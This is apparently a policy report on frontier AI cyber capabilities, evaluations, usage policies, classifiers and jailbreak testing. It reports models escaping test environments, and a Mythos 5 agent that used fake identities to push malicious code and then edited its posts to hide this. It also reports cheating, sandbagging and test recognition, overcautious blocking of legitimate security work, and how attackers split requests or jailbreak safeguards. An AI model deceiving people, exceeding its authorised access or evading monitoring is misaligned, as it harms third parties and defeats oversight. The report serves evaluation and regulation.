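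Another independent test gave eight openly available models one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight identified it, including a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. If cheap models can find the same flaw, Mythos Preview provides close to zero uplift for that flaw. The strength of this evidence depends on how much code the small models had to search, since recognising a mistake in one suspicious passage is far easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Small models also fall behind when they have to build the exploit. In the July assessment on ExploitBench, the strongest open-weight model did not manage to use any of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice. The Zero Energy results are the most direct evidence that newer models add capability, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model a few months earlier, failed every time on a range that its successors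 always solved.

Nobody has answered the objection that these tests leave out human defenders. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automated protection, but still had no security staff to look at an alert and cut off a machine. This omission seems to matter, because in March the NCSC found that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In Irregular's tests of the ability to avoid detection, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra improved on nearly everything else. If a model takes 15 hours to cross a network and sets off alarms on the way, security staff might stop it before it finishes.

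It might also go unnoticed for weeks. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two exercises in which staff of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, broke into a water organisation and a government organisation. The water organisation quickly isolated them and shut down the attempt, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. So having defenders present could have changed the Zero Energy result completely or not at all, and a utility's board can find out which applies to it only by testing its own staff.

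### Tests that reached real systems

Some of the strongest evidence that models can attack real organisations came from accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had got out of a test environment it believed was isolated. They obtained login details, found a zero-day and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the claim, made in much of the press, that the models had gone rogue, because it shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. They argue that the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that nobody had reliably enforced a boundary.

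Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests built by a single partner. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. This partly excuses a model for treating a real company as part of the exercise.

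The case at AISI is harder to explain as a containment failure alone, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and they did not have to break out to get it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35.

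In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was suspicious.

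Woodward and Rogoyski's account only partly fits this case. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. But nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, and AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the model had everything it needed for the intended solution.

AISI's investigators later replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an example from the original run, in which the model reasoned that GitHub, which hosts the project, was "genuinely real" but treated the developers there as part of the test. In the simulations,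 Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this type in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

The failures were mostly lapses in ordinary caution. AISI's testers had accepted open internet access when models were weaker and, by the institute's own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody was watching the test as it ran. General security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the first of the actions. Once alerted, AISI stopped every run within an hour. News of the Hugging Face intrusion had come out on 22 July, before any of this began. In August, CyberScoop reported that a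 private testing firm had also seen its models exploit systems on the open internet.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Its original plan for that reassessment included checking that the intended solution to a test works, and limiting in advance how much damage a model could do if it ignored its instructions. AISI (2026) later wrote that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

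In response to its fourth case, Anthropic searched far more of its own records, roughly 481 million, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The company reported in September that the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That result depends partly on how reliably Claude recognises misconduct by Claude models.

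A model tested without internet access may do worse than it would for a criminal, because real attackers download tools and look things up. Evaluators could reduce this gap by copying the tools and reference material a model is likely to need into the closed environment, but they have to guess what those are. A regulator who compares results from before and after the summer of 2026 should check whether the test conditions changed along with the models.

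### Signs of a poor test

A benchmark usually stops being useful once a model gets a perfect score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 39.0% when OpenAI used a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder benchmark, ExploitGym. The model may have scored lower on the rebuilt version because it had seen some of the older flaws, or articles about them, during training, or the newer flaws may simply be harder. In either case, the rebuilt version, unlike the original, can still show whether the next model is more dangerous, because scores on it have room to rise. To interpret a developer's results, readers need to know when the flaws in the test became public and when the model's training data ends.

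Too small a budget or too basic a set-up, by contrast, makes a model look safer than it is. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap. A harness is the software around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes and recover from errors, and attackers can write one as easily as testers can. It helps to ask the evaluator whether the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out, because if it was, the published figure mainly reflects the budget.

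Test results are also less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested, and hiding this from a model is difficult. In April, AISI put an open-source AI agent into an isolated environment and tried to disguise where it was, but the agent still named the institute and identified one of its operators. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately perform worse, which researchers call sandbagging. In the AISI case, newer Claude models attacked less in the replayed scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that if a model does something harmful while reasoning that the situation is simulated, evaluators should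 still count this as important evidence against the model.

Some models also cheat, reaching the goal without showing the skill being tested. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score, so a good evaluator reads the record of what the model did as well as counting successes.

Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model and little time to test it, and time is becoming a bigger constraint as the tasks get longer. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take more than a week one after another, so it must have run several at once. It tested a pre-release version, which may not match the one that customers use. OpenAI launched the model about two weeks before the results came out on 1 December. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but outsiders had to judge the launch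 without them.

The last warning sign is that only the developer has tested the model. Outside evaluators aren't fully independent either, since they need the developer's permission to run a model without its safeguards. Irregular, for example, carried out its tests in cooperation with OpenAI. But even the prospect of outside review can make a developer check more carefully. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records in July and found three of its four incidents. In August, while gathering files to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it discovered that the search had missed a set of records. Those records included the fourth incident, which had happened seven months earlier.

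## Setting usage rules and blocking harmful requests

A developer that wants to sell a model that can cross a simulated company network has to decide what customers may do with it. It puts these rules in a usage policy, which customers accept along with the product, and relies on software and staff to enforce them.

### What the rules can and cannot do

A usage policy lets honest customers know what is prohibited. It also lets the developer close an account without proving a crime. Because the policy is part of a contract, a breach can support a lawsuit, for instance against a company that resells access. But the policy does nothing to stop someone who ignores it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on attacking computers and networks, which took effect on 15 September 2025. That month the company detected the Chinese espionage campaign running on its coding tool.

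The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). The date for Anthropic's policy comes from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the document. The sanctions listed for Google come from its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
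| Current version | In force since 12 November 2026 | In force since 20 November 2026 | Last changed 17 December 2024 |
| Attacks on other people's systems | Eight listed kinds of conduct, plus a separate rule on critical infrastructure | One clause, which includes "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | No content that facilitates malware, phishing or disruption of services |
| Legitimate security testing | Allowed on the customer's own systems, with the owner's authorisation, or within an authorised bug bounty or disclosure scheme | No specific rule; case-by-case exceptions for approved partners | Possible exceptions, for example where public benefit outweighs harm |
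| Getting round safeguards | Banned without Anthropic's authorisation | Banned, along with "unsolicited safety testing" | Banned |
| Sanctions | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination | Loss of access or other penalties | Notice, then possible restrictions for repeated violations, which can extend to the whole Google account |

The three companies forbid much the same attacks, so the length of a policy is a poor guide to a model's safety. A long list mainly helps legitimate testers see in advance what is allowed. The companies differ more in when they act. Anthropic reserves the right to cut off a customer it only suspects of a violation, while Google describes restricting customers after repeated, confirmed violations. Acting on suspicion is faster but will also restrict more innocent customers.

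Some of the rules apply to people other than attackers. Outsiders who test OpenAI's safeguards without an invitation risk losing their accounts. If a water company lets a Claude model run hazardous plant equipment without a person approving each action, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can stop the equipment at any time. The equipment must also enforce limits, such as maximum pressure, regardless of the model's output. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure without human review. A utility's board can check whether the utility follows these rules, but not whether an attacker does.

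Anthropic's rule on finding vulnerabilities depends on whether the system's owner has agreed, which a classifier cannot reliably check. Anthropic therefore sorts requests by how dangerous the task is, regardless of who is asking.

### Four categories of request

In July 2026 Anthropic published the scheme that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to follow.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
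|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Installing patches | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

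The prohibited category contains tasks that help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading security software, but blocks them anyway because attackers use them so often. The high-risk dual-use category covers ordinary professional work that imitates an attack, which is legitimate or criminal depending only on who the tester is and whether they are authorised.

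Security assessments of industrial control systems, core telecommunications networks and financial infrastructure are high-risk dual use, so Fable 5 should block them. The public model should therefore refuse to help anyone sabotage the water company's pumps, and should also refuse to help a hired expert test whether the pumps could be sabotaged. It should still help staff install a patch or investigate an intrusion. The restriction is defensible because a mistake could cut off a town's water, but the operators with the most at stake get the least testing help from the public model.

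Anthropic made a finer distinction for vulnerability finding. In July, Fable 5 was meant to look for flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not for flaws that only top experts or the strongest models could find. This follows the logic of uplift, which is to restrict a model where it adds to what people can already do, but it is hard to apply. A classifier has to decide whether to allow a search before anyone knows what the search will find. What counts as allowed also changes whenever a rival releases a better model.

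By September Anthropic had relaxed the rule. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the updated model may find software vulnerabilities, but requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs, whose source code the user doesn't have, still go to weaker models. The announcement doesn't specify whether the July limit on the hardest flaws still applies. In December the company tightened its restrictions in one area, when *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended both its rules and its safeguards to new ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

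By design, the cyber classifiers also don't cover fraud or social engineering (tricking people) unless malware or some other technical attack is involved, although other classifiers may. Murray and colleagues estimated the largest increase in risk for amateur phishing, so a regulator should ask which safeguard handles a message that simply persuades an employee to reveal her password.

### The safety margin

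No classifier separates the categories perfectly. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks. If the developer blocks everything above 80, some harmful requests, such as those that score 70, will pass. If it blocks everything above 40, it will catch most of those but also block many harmless requests that score 50. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin.

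Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate users. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may only unlock requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless, and leave the dangerous ones blocked. Fixing a jailbreak can widen the margin further. When Anthropic retrained a classifier in June to stop one reported bypass, the new version flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

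When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so a security team that didn't read its logs could have mistaken the weaker model's work for Fable 5's.

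The fallback reduces the harm from a false alarm because the user still gets some help. However, a blocked attacker can also still get help at the level of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has its own protections, but with a narrower margin, and the attackers in Anthropic's September cases all operated without Fable.

Telling users about a block has a drawback too. It lets honest users know why the answer got worse, but it also shows attackers that a particular wording failed. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be more robust.

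### Why most alarms are false

Suppose customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

100 × 99% = 99 true alarms

999,900 × 1% = 9,999 false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are malicious, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time, because attacks are rare (statisticians call this a low base rate). A better classifier helps, but even one that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests would still raise about ten false alarms for every true one.

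If a person spent five minutes on each flagged request, the 10,098 alarms would take about 840 hours, or a working week for 21 people. A large developer handles far more than a million requests, so people can't check every alarm. Reviewers who try will see about a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one and may well stop paying attention. The software therefore has to block requests on its own, and the developer has to save its reviewers for cases with more evidence.

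A second automated check can reduce the number of false alarms. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes such a check on Claude Opus 5. A detector that takes little compute reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates both the request and the answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the second check confirms 95% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. That leaves 94 true alarms and 500 false ones, so about one in six is now real, but the system misses five more attacks.

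Reviewers can also look at accounts instead of single requests, but the accounts with the most alarms will include both attackers and defenders, because false alarms fall mostly on people who do security work all day. If false alarms were random, an ordinary customer who sent 50 requests would usually set off at most one alarm, while an attacker who sent 50 malicious requests would set off an alarm with nearly every one. The overlap between attackers and defenders is a good reason for the statement in Anthropic's policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

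The published figures are hard to compare with this example. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure counts every fallback, including the justified ones, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK was mistaken in reading it as a false-positive rate. It also covers all users. If 4% of sessions concerned security and the classifiers interrupted every one, the total would still be under 5%, even though defenders would find the model useless.

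### Monitoring and account bans

Monitoring after the fact is meant to catch what the classifiers miss. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for new kinds of attack, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests. Google takes a similar approach with the service companies use to build on its Gemini models. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of all use, with people stepping in when a project repeatedly looks suspicious.

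Reviewing past requests requires records, and many companies don't want a supplier to keep records of theirs. In September, Anthropic responded with a system that will store the data in the customer's own cloud, where the customer by default does any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retained. The live classifiers still apply to them, but Anthropic has much less to search afterwards. These customers are probably low-risk, but thieves steal keys from such companies, as the French-speaking hacktivist did, and a thief's requests wouldn't be retained either.

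When monitoring finds abuse, companies usually ban the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation, so readers can learn almost nothing about cyberattacks from it. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 abusive networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including ones used for scams, propaganda and hacking. It shares some findings with partners, which helps because attackers switch between models.

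A ban works only if the banned person can't return. Anthropic's policy forbids opening a new account after a ban, but Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that in June the company had no immediate way to verify its users' identities. Its revised terms allowed identity checks on consumers but did not cover business customers, including those who connect through an API key. Identity checks would therefore have done little about the stolen keys in Anthropic's misuse cases. Anthropic and OpenAI also prohibit unapproved resale of access, a route the NCSC says attackers use, but a contract clause is unlikely to deter an illegal reseller.

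An attacker can get past a classifier by splitting an attack into requests that each look harmless. A customer might ask one day what an error message means, another day ask for a script that sorts login records, and later ask for a summary of how a type of pump controller stores its settings. A water company's staff might ask for any of these. Even a classifier that judged every individual request correctly would let them all through, because the harm comes from combining them. To catch the attack, the developer has to connect the requests, and it can't do that if they come from unrelated accounts or if some went to a different company's model.

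An attacker who splits a task has to know which pieces he needs and put them together himself. This takes skill that a novice lacks and time that a criminal group hoped to save. Splitting is also harder when a model carries out the attack itself, because each step leaves traces in what the model reads next. On Opus 5, the screening covers files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's words. But the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign passed off a sustained intrusion as defensive testing, which is a reason not to rely too much on these obstacles.

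### The cost to defenders

Security professionals complained about Fable 5 as soon as it came out. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force: "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related." Matt Suiche, a security veteran, found that even a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. SecurityBrief UK's practitioner described tests in which standard terms also set them off, such as CVE, the label for entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other frontier model.

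These complaints are anecdotes, mostly from the model's first weeks, and nobody has counted how many flaws went unrepaired because of a block. But Anthropic itself classifies secure coding and questions about known flaws as benign, so many of the complaints describe requests blocked by mistake. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks.

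Anthropic replied that it started with strict safeguards in order to release the model quickly and would loosen them as they became more precise. It has since done so, announcing in September about 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in November Anthropic recorded a further fall of about 60% in cyber blocks with Fable 5.2. If both reductions applied to the same work, about a sixth of the original blocks would remain.

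Part of the September drop came from a rule change that permitted vulnerability finding, not from better precision. Anthropic also gave 60% as the drop in both false positives and all interventions. The two can match if nearly every intervention was a false alarm, which the base-rate example makes quite plausible. Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, but a count of blocks can't confirm that.

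More precise classifiers will help the developer who wants secure code, but not the expert the water company hires to test its pump controllers. Fable 5 blocks that work deliberately, so she needs either vetted access to a less restricted model or a different tool. For a utility, the overall block rate matters less than the rate for its own work. It could estimate that rate by running a month of past security tasks through the public model and counting in the logs how many answers came from Opus 4.8.

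## Testing whether the safeguards can be bypassed

Fewer blocks help a utility only if attackers still can't bypass the safeguards. Developers and governments test this by having people attack the safeguards, which is called red-teaming. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill, how much time they have and which version of the safeguards they face.

### Who does the testing

Developers start with their own staff, who know how the safeguards work and don't risk losing an account, and then bring in outsiders. Before Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, although the total doesn't show how many of those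 hours came from experts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that the company's outside red-teaming campaigns had found and verified. OpenAI had already used those campaigns to adjust the safeguards, so this result mostly confirms that it fixed the weaknesses it knew about.

The same model's safeguards did worse in AISI's test. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

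Other frontier models have failed as GPT-5.5 did. Speaking in *State of Jailbreaks* when GPT-5 was recent, Davies said his team had tested safeguards with most of the leading developers and had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it attacked. He added that dedicated engineering had made the attacks much harder.

Bug bounties and similar reporting schemes invite anyone to look for jailbreaks, which brings in far more people than a developer could hire. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic opened one for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The weakness of these schemes is in how developers respond to reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix and don't promise to act at all. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit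 that tests models for many of these developers, so unknown researchers probably have even more trouble getting them to act.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only behaviour within the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

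Whether a jailbreak is narrow or universal matters because an intrusion takes many steps, and the attacker may need the model's help with each. An attacker who relies on narrow jailbreaks has to search for a new one at every stage and risks losing the account each time. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker has to find only one and can reuse it to attack other water companies.

Testers disagree on how broad a jailbreak must be to count, so their results can look contradictory. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the security company 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on three Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. FAR.AI tested Opus 4.8 a few weeks later and found no jailbreak that met its definition of universal. The fall from 130 to 11 suggests that Anthropic's safeguards improved a lot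 between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, although 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 within days and calls 11 a minimum.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

Most tests cover one developer's model, and the developer often chooses the requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. The team started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 of these by hand, and the other 1,000 were random combinations.

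The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosives. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three models in the week of 13 July.

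| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per universal jailbreak, all domains | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of finding one for cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
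| Estimated cost of finding one for chemical weapons | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost of finding one for biological weapons | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The headline figures of $58 and $278 cover jailbreaks that were universal in at least one of the five domains, so they are not specific to cyberattacks, and a jailbreak that worked only for explosives would count. In the random search, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. Grok and Gemini therefore seem to have much stronger protection against biological misuse than against cyberattacks, and a regulator who saw only one number per model would miss this.

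The figures also come from two different calculations. FAR.AI calculated the headline figure by dividing its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For the separate domains, it estimated what an attacker would pay to find one and confirm that it worked reliably, discounting near-copies of the same idea. This probably explains why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives $24 for cyber jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 while the full report gives a more careful estimate of $206, though a criminal group could easily afford either.

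FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but some could still exist. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share of universal jailbreaks among such attacks is very probably below 0.3%. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, though, and 0.3% of those would be 300,000. The $14,200 figure, based on the same result, is the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with this method, if one exists. A longer test that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure, so $14,200 partly reflects the size of FAR.AI's test.

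FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say take more resources but are particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. This omission could matter, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, about two months after AISI's experts had found one in only six hours. OpenAI's fixes may have blocked that jailbreak in the meantime, or the experts may have used a kind of attack that FAR.AI didn't try.

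FAR.AI's tests have two other limits that matter for critical systems. They covered conversations, while the operators in Anthropic's misuse cases mostly used the models as agents working through long tasks. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct or how much they would help an attacker. A cheap jailbreak on a model with modest hacking skills may do less damage than an expensive one on Fable 5. Grading errors are a smaller worry for the cyber results. When people checked a sample, they found that the automated graders had missed 11% of the successful cyber jailbreaks and had not counted any failed ones as successes.

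Results like these go out of date quickly, so FAR.AI intended to update the leaderboard with each major release. The July edition predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. A regulator also cannot assume that a newer model is better protected. Grok 4.5 no longer had the weaknesses in biology that expert attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many universal jailbreaks, or more, in the other domains, including cyber.

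### What a 99% block rate means

Developers like to report the share of attacks that their safeguards block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's safeguards block 99% of harmful attempts and that an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Now suppose the developer bans an account after three blocks. Each account gives the attacker up to three tries, and the chance that one of them works is:

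1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

The attacker therefore needs about 34 accounts on average (1 ÷ 0.0297). The ban forces a persistent attacker to keep getting new accounts, though it doesn't make any single attempt less likely to succeed. Needing 34 accounts might discourage a teenager, but probably not a gang that buys stolen API keys in bulk. If the safeguards blocked 99.9% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall to about 10%, and the attacker would need about 334 accounts.

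A success here means one harmful answer. An intrusion that needed ten such answers, each with its own bypass, would take about 340 accounts even at a 99% block rate. FAR.AI's cost estimates include only the price of the queries, so an attacker who keeps losing accounts would pay more than the estimates. Real enforcement is also less mechanical than banning an account after three blocks. OpenAI, for example, may first restrict an account, send it for human review or ask the user to apply for trusted access.

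The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, but often they aren't. If a classifier treats identical prompts identically, sending the same prompt 100 times amounts to a single attempt, with a 1% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each block does better than the formula predicts. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, nearly every later attempt works, so the blocks that would trigger a ban never accumulate. Developers learn too, and a company that notices 20 banned accounts sharing a payment card may ban the 21st before it gets three tries.

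An average block rate also doesn't show how successes are spread among attackers. A 99% block rate could mean that every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, so an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. It could also mean that one attacker in 100 has a jailbreak that always works and the other 99 never succeed. In that case, a randomly chosen attacker who tries 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, but the one with the jailbreak is never blocked. A regulator should therefore ask how often the best known attack succeeds, as well as how often attacks succeed on average.

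### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of two frontier models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 that week. They found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the news reached the government almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the cyber abilities of other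 companies' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

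At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick used export controls, a legal basis that some lawyers dispute. Freifeld reported that he cited the risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

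Talks in Washington were deadlocked by the following Tuesday. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption included the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) noted that Lutnick's letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

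For a few days, the government allowed Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and kept the more heavily protected Fable 5 off the market. Only government-approved organisations could use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could buy Fable 5, so Fable 5 depended much more on the safeguards that were in doubt.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that any information given in the remaining cases is too vague to help an attacker. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But CAISI has not set out its methods and results, and a one-line summary from the company under investigation is much weaker evidence than those would be.

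Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to in return:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report any malicious activity to the government

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Neither condition specifies how hard a model must be to jailbreak, so Anthropic and its customers can't predict whether the next jailbreak will lead to a software update or another shutdown.

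### How serious was the jailbreak?

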